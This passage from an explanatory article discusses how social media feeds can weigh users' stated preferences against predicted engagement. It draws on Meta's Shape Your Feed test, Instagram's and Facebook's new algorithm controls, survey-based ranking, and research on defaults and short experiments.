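where alignment is the match with the profile, engagement is the usual prediction of the user's behaviour, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The table shows two posts for a user who has asked for council news.

| Post | Alignment | Engagement | Score if α = 0.6 | Score if α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council report | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Celebrity gossip | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

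The council report comes first if α is 0.6, and the gossip comes first if it is 0.3. The order switches at about 0.47. The profile is the same in both cases, so a user could edit it carefully and still get a feed that mostly follows her clicks. None of the three ways of giving input lets her set α.

Before the live test, Xu and colleagues checked the scoring model on 1,029 examples labelled by people. It was right 95.8% of the time, but high accuracy is easier to reach because most posts don't match a given profile. About a quarter of the posts it identified as matches were not, and it missed about a quarter of the real matches.

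They also looked at Meta's ordinary prediction that a user will press "Show less". The 90th percentile of that prediction was 0.208 for posts that matched users' profiles and 0.199 for posts that didn't, so a model trained on behaviour barely distinguished what people had said they wanted from everything else. Other language models supplied most of the labels for this comparison, so it is somewhat less reliable than the check against human judgement.

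The live test ran for several months on adults in the United States and Canada. Xu and colleagues allowed input only through the buttons on posts, to separate the effects of the new ranking from those of changes to the interface. They gave one group the full system and another the new buttons with the ordinary ranking, and compared both with Meta's existing feed.

| Measure | New buttons only | Full system |
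|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the controls | +3.30% | +2.90% |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% (not significant) | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% (not significant) | −2.74% |
| Consumption of new interests | −0.03% (not significant) | +0.16% |

The buttons alone got people to give more feedback but did not measurably improve the feed. The improvement came from using that feedback to choose and rank posts. This is also evidence against a placebo effect, since people with the buttons alone had a control that looked the same and kept disliking as many posts as before.

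The improvements are small. For every 1,000 posts that people would have disliked, they disliked about 27 fewer. The average presumably includes many people who never pressed a button, so the effect on those who did could be much larger. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that few users give feedback and that the rest will mostly get the ordinary ranking.

The test didn't measure whether people endorsed the feeds they ended up with. Fewer dislikes could mean that the system understood them better, or that it replaced whatever they complained about with posts that were merely harmless. The first explanation has some support. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that when Facebook used predicted dislikes in its ranking, a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%. But that was a different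 system, and people were asked about single posts, not the direction of their feeds.

The test left out typing and speaking, so it also can't show whether people do better by describing their wishes than by reacting to posts. Reacting is probably easier, but a button on a post can only bring up wishes related to that post.

### Controls that people can use now

Meta has since given many users a way to describe what they want. Instagram tested a panel called "Your Algorithm" in late 2025 and then opened it to all U.S. viewers of Reels, its short videos. People can add or remove interests and watch sample videos for each one, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*. The Ukrainian news report *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* (Сизов, 2026) dates the Reels launch to December 2025 and the extension to Instagram's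 main feed and Explore page to June 2026.

Facebook followed in October 2026. Its version covers the main feed and Reels, and lets people type what they want into a chatbot (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it. Recommendations change immediately. The follow-up questions serve the same purpose as the buttons in Shape Your Feed.

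Threads has a similar feature, according to 24matins' *L’algorithme de Facebook va désormais écouter vos consignes* (2026), a French report on the Facebook launch. Particle.news' *Meta Introduces Instagram 'Your Algorithm' in U.S. as Facebook Adopts Instagram-Style Redesign* mentioned that Meta was working on a "Dear Algo" command for Threads when Instagram's panel first appeared.

Particle.news also notes that Instagram's panel opens with a list of interests that AI has detected, which users can confirm, remove or add to. This saves people from writing a list from scratch, and a wrong guess may remind them of what they do want. But the list comes from their behaviour, so a man who watches political quarrels every night would find politics already on it. If he leaves it there, the system might count that as agreement. The research on menus and starting values suggests that many people would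 accept more interests from such a list than they would have written themselves.

Other services offer more thorough control to people willing to put in the effort. *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes Graze Social and SkyFeed, which let people build and share feeds for Bluesky. It also describes Surf, which combines posts from several networks.

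Most people will probably not use these controls. Cunningham and colleagues based their report on a workshop with 18 people from industry and academia, including staff from seven large platforms. Most of the platforms said that at most a few percent of users use ranking controls other than following accounts. Prompts and better placement can help, and one platform had increased participation as much as tenfold.

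Defaults matter even more. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72% of people chose to hide the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the option on, while 35% kept it on when it was on by default. The true share of people who prefer to hide likes could fall between those figures or outside them. A platform that treated people's settings as considered wishes would mostly be measuring the effect of its own default.

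### Asking a few people and predicting the rest

Platforms can also learn stated preferences from people who never open a settings page, by showing a short survey to a random sample of them. A model then learns to predict how everyone else would answer, and the ranking formula uses that prediction alongside predicted clicks. Random sampling avoids relying on the unusual people who use controls. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys about single posts or videos this way.

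Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey that asks some Facebook viewers how well the video they have just seen matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. According to the viewers, only 48.3% of the videos that the company's earlier methods had identified as matching their interests did so. A model trained on the survey raised this to 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the videos that did match, compared with 45.4% for the earlier methods.

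Meta now gives a modest boost to videos that the model expects viewers to rate highly. In tests on more than 10 million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and engagement rose by 5.2%. The gain in ratings is partly circular because the same survey trained the model and measured its success. The rise in engagement is more surprising if stated and revealed preferences conflict as much as the crisps example suggests. They may conflict less over short videos, or Meta may have released only versions that improved both.

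The survey records a hasty stated preference, though Meta calls what it measures "true interest". Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) places user signals on a scale from impulsive to deliberative. An answer between two videos takes more thought than a swipe, but much less than an evening spent considering what one uses the feed for. Someone might honestly rate a video of a quarrel 5 out of 5 for interest and still want to see no more quarrels.

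Predictions for individuals are also weak. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Some of the rest must be noise in the answers, which no model could predict. A signal this weak can still improve the average feed across millions of users, but it would be a poor reason to overrule something a particular user has said.

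The wording of the question matters too. Workshop participants found that people answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" quite differently. If a question sets a low bar, such as whether a post was worth the user's time, nearly everyone answers 4 or 5. Platforms have also tested wordings to find ones whose answers agree with their existing measures of quality. Cunningham and colleagues mention a claim by former Facebook employees that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers tracked misinformation. There may be good reasons to show people less misinformation, but a company that picks a question for the answers it produces learns less about what users want than it would seem from the survey.

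Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey predictions was associated with continued long-term use of the service, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Continued use can be measured without asking people anything, but as a substitute for later approval it has the same weakness as other behaviour, because people also keep returning to things they wish they could give up.

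Surveys may be less common in ranking than the workshop suggests. The Knight-Georgetown Institute finds that platforms more often use them to gauge general opinion than to order feeds directly, because surveys annoy users and give noisy answers. It names Pinterest as an exception. Pinterest asks people how inspiring and relevant they find what they see, and uses the answers to evaluate new ranking models before release.

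Even a good survey can mislead a company that stops measuring too soon. Facebook once removed some quality checks, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but had recovered and was growing after three months. Cunningham and colleagues report that tests used to decide whether to release a feature usually last one or two weeks, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that most platforms run few comparisons longer than three months.
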